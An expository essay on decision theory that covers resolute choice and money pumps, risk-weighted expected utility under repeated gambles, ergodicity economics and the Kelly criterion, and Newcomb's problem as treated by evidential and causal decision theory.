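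Together, these conditions imply independence, and each of the three agents gives up a different one. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent gives up the condition about machines, since it would tell a machine to enter and take the gamble but will not enter if it has to make the later choice itself. The resolute agent gives up separability, since it takes the gamble after a lucky draw but would take the $2,400 if offered the same two options without a draw first.

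McClennen's agent does this by letting its initial evaluation determine its later choices. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, reaches the same behaviour by changing how the agent evaluates what remains. Machina argues that a risk that the agent bore but that did not come about is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", and can still affect the value of the remaining options. At a later choice, the agent puts each remaining option back into the original lottery, along with the branches that did not happen, and applies its original rule to the whole lottery.

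In Allais's ticket example, once a red ticket has come up, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) agent can keep a million or take the big bet. If it decided afresh, it would take the bet. Under Machina's method, its choice depends on what the white tickets would have paid.

| White tickets would have paid | Keep the million | Take the big bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 1 | 0.9901 | Keep the million |
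| $0 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | Take the big bet |

These are the values of Allais's four gambles, so the agent always does what it would have planned before the draw. Lotito regards the two models as substantially equivalent, and they do lead to the same actions. But McClennen's agent may have to choose an option it now likes less, while Machina's agent still prefers the planned option when it chooses. This difference matters for the objections to resolute choice.

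### What a complete plan guarantees

*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) describes resolute choice as a procedure. The agent lists every plan the decision tree allows, works out the lottery each plan produces, picks the best lottery and follows its plan throughout.

With this procedure, an agent that adopts an undominated plan and carries it out cannot suffer a sure loss, provided that the tree is finite, the agent knows all of it in advance, and the chance events do not depend on the agent's plan. One plan dominates another if it gives a better result in every state, where a state is a full description of how every chance event turns out.

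An agent that adopts an undominated plan and carries it out cannot end up worse off in every state than it would have been under another plan available from the start. The agent gets exactly what its plan gives in each state, so a plan that would have left it better off in every state would dominate the one it adopted, contradicting the assumption that the adopted plan was undominated.

The proof needs only a way to find an undominated plan, so it doesn't use independence. Any rule that scores a dominating plan above the plan it dominates will find one, because a dominated plan can't have the top score. REU is such a rule. In the altered version of McClennen's tree, paying $1 for the gamble is a dominated plan, so the agent will never adopt it.

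The guarantee is modest, because a reckless plan can be undominated if it does slightly better than the alternatives in one very unlikely state. An agent that picked at random among undominated plans would be just as safe from a sure loss. The guarantee also fails for some infinite trees. Gustafsson describes a trader who offers an endless series of trades, each worth more than the last, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent never stops. Stopping at any point is worse than stopping one trade later, and never stopping is worst of all, so no undominated plan exists. Expected-utility maximizers face the same problem, so the example gives them no advantage over agents that violate independence.

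### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

The guarantee assumes that the agent carries out its plan, and Gustafsson doubts that a rational agent with these preferences would. In Thornley's summary of the objection, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences, which does not defend the original ones. Gustafsson reaches this conclusion by distinguishing six possible accounts of resoluteness.

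On the *counter-preferential* approach, the agent in McClennen's tree takes the gamble even though it now prefers the $2,400. Gustafsson objects that the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, so nothing is left to justify acting against them. A defender can reply that the plan serves the agent's ends, since following it is better than what the agent would have got without a plan. That was a good reason to adopt the plan, but after the lucky draw the agent can drop it and take a sure $2,400, which it prefers to the gamble.

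The *conservative* approach avoids this problem by telling the agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This could help an agent that can't compare its options, though Gustafsson thinks it wouldn't be irrational for such an agent to abandon its plan either. But it can't help the player here, who does prefer the $2,400.

Two other approaches suppose that adopting a plan changes the agent. Under the *revision* approach, the agent comes to prefer whatever the plan requires. The agent then escapes the trader, but only by losing the preferences that the money-pump argument was meant to criticize. Under the *constraint* approach, the agent becomes unable to deviate, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of ordinary planning, since people can usually break their plans.

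Both approaches also add an option to the decision tree. Entering the game with altered preferences or a binding commitment is a separate option from simply entering, and it may have a price. If the price is high enough, the agent will reject that option and face the original problem again.

The remaining approaches give the agent a reason to value keeping to its plans. On the *second-order* approach, the agent still prefers the $2,400, but a higher-order preference for keeping to plans overrides this. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its overall preferences, and the axioms apply to those preferences. This leads to the *fine-grained* approach, on which the real options are "the gamble, having kept to the plan" and "$2,400, having abandoned it". An agent can prefer the first without any conflict.

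Gustafsson argues that it would be irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, because having once adopted a plan gives no reason to follow it when the original reasons no longer apply. A dislike of being exploited doesn't help either, because once the player has refused to pay for the commitment, there is no exploitation left to avoid, and it will take the $2,400. The player knows this from the start, so when it decides whether to pay, getting the gamble for free is not an option.

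These replies are not equally strong. The objections to the revision and constraint approaches show that an agent with a new preference or restriction is no longer the agent the argument was about. The objection to the fine-grained approach depends on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Many people do care about being the kind of person who finishes what they start. But if they care enough, their preferences over the full outcomes may satisfy independence, in which case they are not examples of rational agents who violate it.

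### Was the preference for the whole plan all along?

*On The Independence Axiom* replies to Thornley that an agent may have had only one preference from the beginning, for a certain course of events as a whole. Following the plan then neither violates this preference nor changes it. The dilemma seems to arise only if we assume that the agent's real preferences at each point are about what can still happen from there.

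The author's example, an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, isn't a good test. When every bet multiplies wealth, this agent makes the same choices as one that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, and that agent satisfies independence. If it reconsidered its plan at any point, it would choose the same action, so it never needs to be resolute. As one commenter pointed out, the example needs a case in which the agent would choose differently if it reconsidered.

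The red ticket is such a case. If the REU agent evaluates whole lotteries in Machina's way, it prefers keeping the million both before and after the draw, by 1 to 0.9901. So the reply describes a possible agent that avoids both sides of the dilemma. The reply would not work for the drug user, whose craving is a new desire that the original plan has to overcome.

But the agent's behaviour is still hard to justify. It turns down a bet that it would accept if someone offered the same bet and the same million in a fresh choice, or if the white tickets had been worthless. Its only reason to refuse is a million dollars it would have received on a ticket that did not come up. Buchak's account of risk explains why the white tickets matter before the draw, when they are part of the spread of possible results, but it is less clear why they should matter once the agent knows that the ticket is red.

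In Machina's best-known example of a past risk that matters, the parent tosses a coin for the gift and then wants the winner to have it. Gustafsson answers that a gift won fairly is a different outcome from one handed out unfairly. No such difference is obvious in the case of the million. Gustafsson also thinks Machina shows only that an agent's earlier choices can affect the value of its present options. It doesn't follow that options the agent could have chosen earlier, but didn't, can also affect that value.

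Each side's argument relies on a premise the other rejects. Gustafsson's dilemma depends on the assumption that present preferences concern only what can still happen, which a resolute theorist denies. When only money is at stake, though, Gustafsson's assumption is more natural, and a defender of the resolute agent needs to explain why the missing million still matters.

People often behave as if they were resolute. Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, classified people with dynamically inconsistent preferences, using an experiment that recorded both their decisions and their evaluations. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. This suggests that the sophisticated agent of the money-pump literature poorly describes how people choose, but it does not show whether those who kept to their plans were right to do so.

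### Must planning and doing agree?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects to rules like Buchak's using problems in which the agent has only one real choice to make, rather than a series. His single-choice principle is that, in such problems, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must also be the rational thing to do once the agent reaches it.

Suppose there is no trader, a white ticket pays $1M, and the agent's only choice comes if she draws a red ticket, when she can keep the million or take the big bet. REU recommends planning to keep the million, but once she has drawn a red ticket it recommends the bet. The plan and the later choice agree in every tree of this kind only if adding a shared possibility to two options never reverses their ranking, as independence requires. Buchak's risk function must then be r(p) = p, which gives expected utility.

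Since there is only one choice, the agent has no later choices to predict and no earlier decision to honour. Buchak's reply to Briggs, that a sophisticated agent can't choose its whole strategy at once, therefore doesn't apply here. But Weatherson accepts that violating the principle leads to no sure loss, so the objection is only that the agent is inconsistent.

The principle rests on the idea that "What should I do if the ticket is red?" and "The ticket is red; what should I do?" are the same question. Resolute theorists deny this because an agent making a plan is choosing between whole gambles, whose value depends partly on what happens if the ticket is white. Asking what to do with the red ticket alone considers only part of each gamble, and the gamble that is better in that part need not be better overall.

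A resolute agent acts as it planned, so it can satisfy the principle as stated. The principle rules out Buchak's function only if the agent must also answer the later question by considering only the red ticket. That requirement is separability again, although Weatherson's version makes it look more attractive than the money pumps do. When people ask themselves what they would do if their train were late, most do not expect the answer to depend on what would have happened if it had been on time.

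### Foresight, and the branches that did not happen

The guarantee covers only offers that the agent has foreseen. Suppose the REU agent pays $5,000 to exchange Allais's gamble B for gamble A without knowing that someone will offer it the big bet on a red ticket. It has no plan for this offer, and if it decides afresh, it loses the $5,000 just as the naive agent did.

Machina's method does better, because the agent can put the new option into the original lottery and see that keeping the million scores 0.995 and the new option about 0.985. But no rule, including expected utility, protects against every surprise. Gustafsson's money pumps work on agents that know all the offers in advance, so a resolute agent can avoid them with no more foresight than Gustafsson already assumes.

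Agents rarely face real decisions with a complete decision tree, and Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers trees that the agent cannot fully foresee. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that we should judge an agent's consistency by the contingencies it envisages and plans for, rather than those a theorist selects. This is a reasonable test of consistency, but a trader can still approach the agent in a contingency it never considered.

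A resolute agent must also keep track of things that did not happen, including choices it never had to make. In an example adapted from Wakker, a fair coin toss determines which of two choices an agent will face. Each choice is between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100. The coin lands heads. The table shows the score of each combination of choices under a rank-dependent rule that uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of how people weight money and probability.

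| | Would have gambled on tails | Would have taken $40 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on heads | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Take $40 on heads | 23.9 | 25.7 |

Taking the $40 is better only if the agent would also have taken it on tails, because the two choices together then make $40 certain. So the agent can't decide what to do on heads without settling what it would have done on tails. Wakker argues that a resolute agent should pair each remaining option with the choice on tails that suits it best, and should therefore take the $40 here. Wakker adds that anyone who finds this undesirable should question resolute choice itself.

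In principle, the agent would have to do this for every risk it has ever run. Machina suggests that it can ignore events from long ago once they no longer have much influence on its present options. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives an exact version of this idea for agents whose tastes depend on their past. Such an agent can treat two histories as one if they lead to the same physical situation, if it would rank and value every plan from there the same way after either history, and if the histories will remain equivalent whatever happens next. But Haskell's histories record only what the agent has consumed and observed, and Machina's agent also needs to know what it might have received.

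The agent must also decide where its decision tree begins. If the REU agent starts the tree before the draw, it keeps the million on a red ticket, but if it starts the tree after the draw, it takes the big bet. Two agents with the same money, beliefs and attitude to risk can choose differently because one planned before the draw and the other after it.

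## What happens when the agent faces many choices?

Someone who expects to face thousands of risky choices could plan for all of them together. The combined results of a lifetime of gambles are distributed very differently from the result of one, so an agent who rejects independence might still choose much as expected utility theory recommends.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) discusses a conversation that the economist Paul Samuelson reported in 1963. Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Taking the hundred bets seems sensible, because they gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

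Samuelson proved that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce, they must also refuse the series of 100. Suppose the colleague has played 99 bets and may skip the last. They would rather skip it whatever their wealth is by then, so by independence they prefer 99 bets to 100. They prefer 98 to 99 by the same reasoning, and so on down to none. Someone who rejects independence need not accept the first step, because they may dislike the last bet on its own but want it as part of the hundred.

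### Many small gambles

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argues that such an agent should still follow expected utility in most situations. The argument takes a utility scale as given and replaces independence with two conditions. First, the agent must value a gamble at almost its mean when the standard deviation (roughly, how far results typically fall from the mean) is small compared with the mean. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any gamble with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ. Second, the agent must never prefer a gamble with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain.

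Suppose the agent will be offered n independent gambles, each with mean β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. The total has mean nβ. Its standard deviation is at most K√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard deviation divided by the mean is at most K/(β√n), which falls towards zero as n grows. The table shows this for Samuelson's bet, with utility equal to money. The last column gives the value per bet to the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) agent with r(p) = p².

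| Number of bets | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 3 | −$25.00 |
| 3 | $150 | $260 | 1.7 | $3.13 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.3 | $41.55 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | 0.03 | $49.15 |

By the first condition, the agent prefers the whole package to a sure (1 − ε)nβ once n is large enough. If it refused more than a fraction ε of the gambles, the total mean of the rest would be below that amount, and by the second condition it could not value them above their mean. The agent must therefore accept nearly all of the gambles. If the gambles have different means, the ones it accepts must account for nearly all of the package's total mean.

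The first condition is stronger than it looks. An agent who cares above all about the worst case violates it. A million of Samuelson's bets could all lose, so this agent refuses them however many are offered. REU with r(p) = p² satisfies the condition, because a gamble's REU is never more than about 0.58 standard deviations below its mean. The gambles must also be independent, which rules out a hundred investments that would all fail in the same crash. Finally, the total utility must be the sum of the gambles' utilities, and the agent must judge the gambles together.

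### Thoma's dilemma for risk-weighted utility

Buchak's theory seems very well suited to the preferences of Samuelson's colleague. The REU agent in the table refuses one or two bets but accepts any package of three or more. By an exact calculation, the agent values a package of 100 bets at $4,155, slightly more than the $4,004.56 that Thoma reports.

But people are usually offered such bets one at a time. Suppose the colleague gets one offer a day for a hundred days and learns the results at the end. A sophisticated agent knows it would refuse the last bet, so it treats the second-to-last as if it were the last, and by the same reasoning refuses them all. It would pay thousands of dollars to be forced to accept them. A resolute agent accepts every bet, as it planned on the first day. Critics of expected utility who recommend resolute choice therefore need to say how far ahead the agent should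 plan.

Nobody can consider everything at once, so agents have to simplify their decisions. Thoma, following the philosopher James Joyce, holds that a simplified decision is rational only if the agent has good reason to think it would choose the same way after considering everything relevant. An expected-utility maximizer can meet this condition while judging independent gambles one at a time, if their utilities can be added together, but the value an REU agent puts on a gamble depends on what else is at stake.

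In Thoma's example, a commuter can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train, which may arrive late or may arrive early enough to leave time for a coffee. If the utilities match those in Samuelson's bet, a commuter who plans two days at a time will cycle on both days, and one who plans three days at a time will take the train on all three. If the two-day plan also includes a choice between a reliable, bland lunch and a risky one, the train becomes the better choice on both days, although lunch has no effect on the journey.

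An agent faces many small gambles over a lifetime. Buchak proved that as a gamble is repeated more times, the average risk-weighted expected utility (REU) per repetition approaches the gamble's expected utility. Thoma expects much the same for a mixture of different small gambles but has no general proof. A resolute REU agent who considers all these choices together would then treat small risks almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer does. But Buchak's theory was supposed to explain, among other things, caution about small risks.

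A defender could let agents choose how far ahead to plan, or drop the requirement to be resolute. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then allow the colleague to accept all, some or none of the hundred bets, depending on how the colleague grouped them. An agent with a cautious risk function who planned far ahead could take more risks than a bolder agent who considered each bet alone. The risk function would then no longer capture the stable trait Buchak meant it to describe, which lies between prudence and venturesomeness. The theory therefore either agrees with expected utility about small risks or gives little guidance about them.

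It might seem that rare and large choices escape this argument. However, small risks elsewhere can change even the Allais choices. Take the REU agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M, and add the same independent, bell-shaped uncertainty about the rest of its life to every gamble. Write g for the amount by which this uncertainty would lower the value of a sure thing. It lowers the value of gamble B by only about 0.80g, because B is already uncertain:

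A: 1 − g

B: 0.9901 − 0.80g

The agent prefers A only if g is below about 0.05, meaning the standard deviation of the added uncertainty is below about 9% of the utility of the million. With more uncertainty, the agent chooses B and D, as an expected-utility maximizer would. If utility rises in proportion to money up to the first million, 9% is about $90,000, and many people are less certain than that about their lifetime earnings. The limit depends on the utilities and the risk function, but a defender of REU has to check that the Allais preference remains under a realistic amount of uncertainty.

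### Choosing how to choose

Thoma's agent faces many gambles and adds up their results, but a related difficulty arises for an agent who will face only one decision and does not know which. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) propose testing a decision theory by using it to choose among "picking strategies", which specify an option for each decision the agent might face. A theory is self-undermining if it rules out the strategy of following its own recommendations.

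The simplest example presents Allais's gambles as instructions to a stockbroker. An investor thinks there is an 11% chance of being offered a choice between two stocks. Safe pays £1M for certain, and Risky pays £5M with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the offer doesn't come, the investor receives £1M. The investor must tell the broker in advance which stock to pick.

Risky works like the big bet in the money pumps, so once the offer has come, the REU agent prefers it to Safe, by 1.65 to 1. Before the offer, though, telling the broker to pick Safe amounts to choosing Allais's gamble A, and telling the broker to pick Risky amounts to choosing gamble B. The agent prefers A, by 1 to 0.9901. So under the theory, the investor should pick Risky when the offer comes but must not tell the broker in advance to pick it.

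Someone with the Allais preferences might instead prefer Safe when the offer comes. If so, suppose the investor gets nothing if there is no offer. The instructions then match gambles C and D, so the investor should tell the broker to pick Risky. If the investor is indifferent between the two stocks, adding £1 to every Risky payoff makes Risky better when the offer comes, but the investor still prefers to tell the broker to pick Safe. Pettigrew and colleagues show that violations of independence produce such cases in general, because a chance of getting Z instead of choosing between X and Y is also a chance of facing a different decision.

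Expected utility passes the test. If the state of the world is independent of which decision D comes up, the value of a strategy s is

EU(s) = Σ P(D)·EU(the option s picks in D)

Picking the best option in every decision makes each term in the sum as large as possible, so no other strategy has a higher total, however likely the various decisions are. This also holds when facing a particular decision carries information about the world, as long as the agent updates on it. But the result assumes, as Savage's theory does, that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent picks. It therefore doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where some causal decision theorists would pay to become a different kind of chooser before the prediction is made.

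Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, an earlier draft, gives two arguments that a decision theory must recommend itself. The first is that money pumps show only that a theory does badly in certain situations, and it might make up for this in others. Weighing good performance against bad under uncertainty is itself a problem for decision theory, so the way to avoid begging the question is to judge the theory by its own standards. The second, more direct argument is that if a self-undermining theory were correct, its verdict that no one may choose by it would also be correct, but it cannot be irrational to choose as the correct theory recommends. Passing the test is not enough, since a theory that permits everything also passes.

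One reply is that theories of risk are meant for ordinary decisions, not for choices among strategies. This is unconvincing, because the investor's instructions are ordinary gambles with stated probabilities and prizes. Another reply is that the investor should change their probabilities when the offer comes, so that the planned choice looks best. This would make the plan and the later choice agree, but the investor would have to become more worried about the risky company on learning of an offer that is no evidence about it. A resolute agent can reply more simply that it follows the instruction it would have given the broker and that the later choice should not be judged alone, so the example gives it no new reason to accept separability.

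Another objection is that the investor's beliefs are contrived. Real uncertainty covers many possible decisions, and an agent with more natural beliefs might choose to keep using the theory. Pettigrew and colleagues tested this for choices between two acts with two possible states, drawing the utilities at random from a range of distributions. They used risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, with k from 0.5 to 2. In every case they tried except k = 1, which is expected utility, an agent using the theory would prefer a strategy that fits a different value of k.

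These results do not show that the agent would rather maximize expected utility. In the earlier draft, an agent with k = 2 who gave one state a probability of 0.3 and considered all utilities equally likely preferred values of k between 1.2 and 2 to its own, but did not prefer k = 1, which is expected utility maximization. In another of Pettigrew's tests, with bets at random prices, the agent with k = 2 preferred to be slightly more cautious, with k = 2.1. There is no general theorem for natural beliefs, so a defender can still look for a risk function that an agent with the beliefs people actually have would prefer to keep.

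### Bets that compound

*On The Independence Axiom* objects to Armstrong's argument because it requires gains and losses to add up, while wealth often compounds. If someone stakes all their wealth each round on a fair coin that adds 50% on heads and takes 40% on tails, their mean gain is 5% a round. After two rounds, $100 becomes $225 with two heads, $90 with one head and one tail in either order, and $36 with two tails. The mean is $110.25, but there is a 75% chance of a loss.

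A typical round multiplies wealth by √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150, but the median is 52 cents, and only 14% of players are ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high mean. The spread relative to the mean also grows with repetition, and after 100 rounds the standard deviation is more than 4,000 times the mean.

The physicist Ole Peters has built an approach called ergodicity economics on this difference. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time in one history equals its average across all possible histories at one moment. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, since average wealth across histories grows while wealth in nearly every history shrinks. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that paying attention to this resolves many puzzles. He proposes ranking gambles by how fast they make wealth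 grow over time.

For compounding bets, this rule has a familiar form. If wealth after T rounds is W_T, its growth rate per round is

(1/T)·log(W_T/W₀) = the average of the logarithms of the T multipliers

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the expected logarithm of one multiplier. Ranking repeated compounding bets by long-run growth is therefore the same as ranking them by expected log wealth, which was Bernoulli's rule. For the coin, the expected logarithm is ½log 1.5 + ½log 0.6 = −0.053, so an agent following the rule would not stake everything.

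An agent that maximizes the growth rate of its wealth would still bet on the coin, but with only part of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth each round, the growth rate is ½log(1 + 0.5f) + ½log(1 − 0.4f), which is highest at f = ¼. Choosing stakes this way is called the Kelly criterion.

| Stake each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 |
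| A quarter | $346 | $186 |
| Nothing | $100 | $100 |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Armstrong's argument applies again if the agent's utility is the logarithm of wealth. Over many rounds, the total is then very likely to differ from its mean by only a small fraction of that mean. Compounding therefore doesn't refute Armstrong's theorem, but whether the argument covers compounding bets depends on the utility scale, which the theorem takes as given.

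*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) goes further, claiming that an expected-utility maximizer is certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the one that matches the process. This is too strong, because someone with the utility function u(w) = −1/w, who is more cautious than Bernoulli, would stake about an eighth of their wealth on each toss, and their wealth would typically grow by about 0.5% a round, compared with 0.6% for the Kelly bettor. The claim does hold for an agent who values every dollar equally and so stakes everything every round.

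Long-run growth is also not everyone's goal. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out that a player with large savings outside the game and only ten rounds to play has no obvious reason to care about the typical growth of the stake. If the player has $1M elsewhere and $100 on the table, even maximising the expected logarithm of their total wealth means staking the whole $100 every time. Another commenter imagined someone who has one dollar, needs two, and has no other way to get the money. For that person, a gamble with poor long-run growth may be better than not playing.

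### Does ranking by growth break independence?

The growth rule satisfies independence when bets compound, because it then amounts to maximizing expected log wealth. It also satisfies independence when each round adds or subtracts fixed dollar amounts, because growth is then measured in dollars per round and the rule ranks gambles by their mean.

A person following the rule can, however, accept a gamble in one kind of process and refuse a gamble with the same first step in the other. Suppose the person has $1,000 and is offered an even chance of ending the first round with $1,600 or $500. If each round adds $600 or subtracts $500, the mean gain is $50 a round and the person accepts. If each round adds 60% or subtracts 50%, wealth typically shrinks by about 11% a round and the person refuses.

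*On The Independence Axiom* argues that this breaks the axiom. The shared prospect Z may itself be a process, and its type could determine whether the agent evaluates the whole gamble by its mean or its expected logarithm, so changing Z could reverse the preference between X and Y. A commenter replied that the agent may have log utility throughout and adopt different policies in different environments. When fixed-sum bets are small compared with wealth, someone with log utility evaluates them almost by their means anyway. When the bets are large, log utility seems to serve long-run growth better, since two losses in a row in the example would leave the person with nothing.

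The post's author replies that the theory does require risk neutrality about fixed-sum bets, including large ones. If so, the agent has no single ranking of lotteries over money, because the ranking depends on the process. Including the process in the outcome would remove the apparent conflict, but the agent would then have to compare growth of $50 a round with growth of 5% a round. Another commenter concluded that the theory violates completeness, because no single formula covers both. The author would use a different formula for each lottery, but using separate formulas doesn't determine how to compare their results or how to evaluate a gamble that might lead to either process. Until the theory has a rule for such gambles, it is unclear whether it breaks independence or only leaves some prospects unranked.

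Many economists reject the approach for other reasons. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticized Peters in the journal that had published the original article. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the approach has produced few testable implications and is therefore not falsifiable. This seems too harsh if the process alone determines the formula. The theory then predicts that the same person will be cautious about compounding bets and indifferent to risk in bets for fixed sums, which experiments could check. It also implies that two people with the same wealth in the same process should take the same risks, although people vary in how cautious they are. Expected utility theory allows for this variation by giving them different utility functions. A supporter of the growth rule could say that the two people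 see themselves as being in different processes, but if the supporter can decide this after seeing their choices, Toda's objection is correct.

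## What goes wrong when the world predicts the choice?

In the gambles so far, a coin toss or a draw of tickets settled the outcome, and the odds did not depend on what the agent would choose. In Newcomb's problem, the odds may depend on the agent's choice, because someone has predicted it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. She is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all this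 and cares only about money. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that in Nozick's version both boxes were opaque and the predictor had no stated accuracy.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and utility equals money, two-boxing has an expected utility of 501,000 and one-boxing has 500,000. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes the problem using a decision table with different columns.

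| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the prediction has a 99% chance of being right, one-boxing now has an expected utility of 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. This calculation and the earlier one both multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. The earlier one holds fixed the chance that the box is full, while this one holds fixed the chance that the predictor is right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine which to hold fixed, so expected utility theory can't rank the two choices until we add a supposition rule.

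Holding the columns fixed is not always right. A student might reason that, whether they pass or fail an exam, they would have been happier without studying. This ignores that studying raises the chance of passing. The probabilities must therefore depend on the action, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree about how.

### Two formulas

Let A be an action and let S range over the possible states of the world. The two theories score A as follows:

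Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A)·u(A and S)

Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S)·u(A and S)

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A). It measures how likely S is once the agent learns that they do A. P(A > S) is the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978.

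*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) illustrates the difference with watches. Learning that someone has a Rolex instead of a Timex makes it more likely that they are rich. But if they got a Rolex, they would be poorer, because Rolexes cost more.

Stalnaker's formula is hard to apply when chance is involved, because there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Lewis avoided this in 1981 by using "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. The agent averages each act's value over these hypotheses, using the same probabilities for every act. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is empty and that it is full, in which case one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000.

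*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes the same difference using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An evidential agent calculates conditional probabilities from the unaltered diagram. A causal agent first deletes the arrows leading into its own choice, so the choice no longer carries information about its causes.

Let q be the agent's probability, before choosing, that the opaque box is full.

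| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.99·1,000,000 + 0.01·0 = 990,000 | 1,000,000q |
| Two-box | 0.01·1,001,000 + 0.99·1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing, as it would for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing, which is $1,000 better whatever q is.

### The case for each choice

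The main argument for two-boxing is dominance. The opaque box is already full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent can follow the advice without hearing it.

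One-boxers point to the results. A hundred one-boxers would leave with about $99 million between them, and a hundred two-boxers with about $1.1 million. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, it seems odd to call the poorer group rational.

Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Schwarz compares one-boxers with people who fly business class, who are richer on average than other passengers, but not because they fly business class. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while most two-boxers could only choose between nothing and $1,000.

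Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that this assumes what is in dispute. They agree that a predictor could reward people for following a silly theory, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would be unfair. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, however the person reaches it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

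This shows that the problem doesn't reward a particular way of thinking, but the causal theorist objects that by the time the agent chooses, it is too late to influence the prediction. Before the prediction, a causal agent would pay to become a one-boxer, because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is itself irrational. Like the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) agent who, before seeing a red ticket, wants to commit to keeping a million, the causal agent would make a plan that it would reject when the time came to carry it out.

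Some philosophers think the agent should take only one box if the predictor is perfect, because the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel replies that a one-boxer would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. That is true if we hold the boxes' contents fixed, but his argument requires the agent to give weight to an outcome they are certain will never happen. A one-boxer has no reason to accept this unless they already think choices should be judged by what they cause.

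### Smoking and other realistic cases

The same conflict can arise without a predictor, whenever a worse action is correlated with a good state that it doesn't cause. Suppose two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing gives a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so CDT recommends it. But suppose the prisoners think alike, and each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Under EDT, the expected sentence is then 4 years for confessing and 2.4 years for staying silent, so EDT recommends silence.

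Voting can be similar. Someone who supports a candidate in a close election may find voting inconvenient, care only about the result, and be almost sure that one vote won't decide it. CDT then implies that they should stay at home. But if they also think that 1% or 2% of the candidate's supporters will reach the same decision for the same reasons, EDT probably implies that they should vote.

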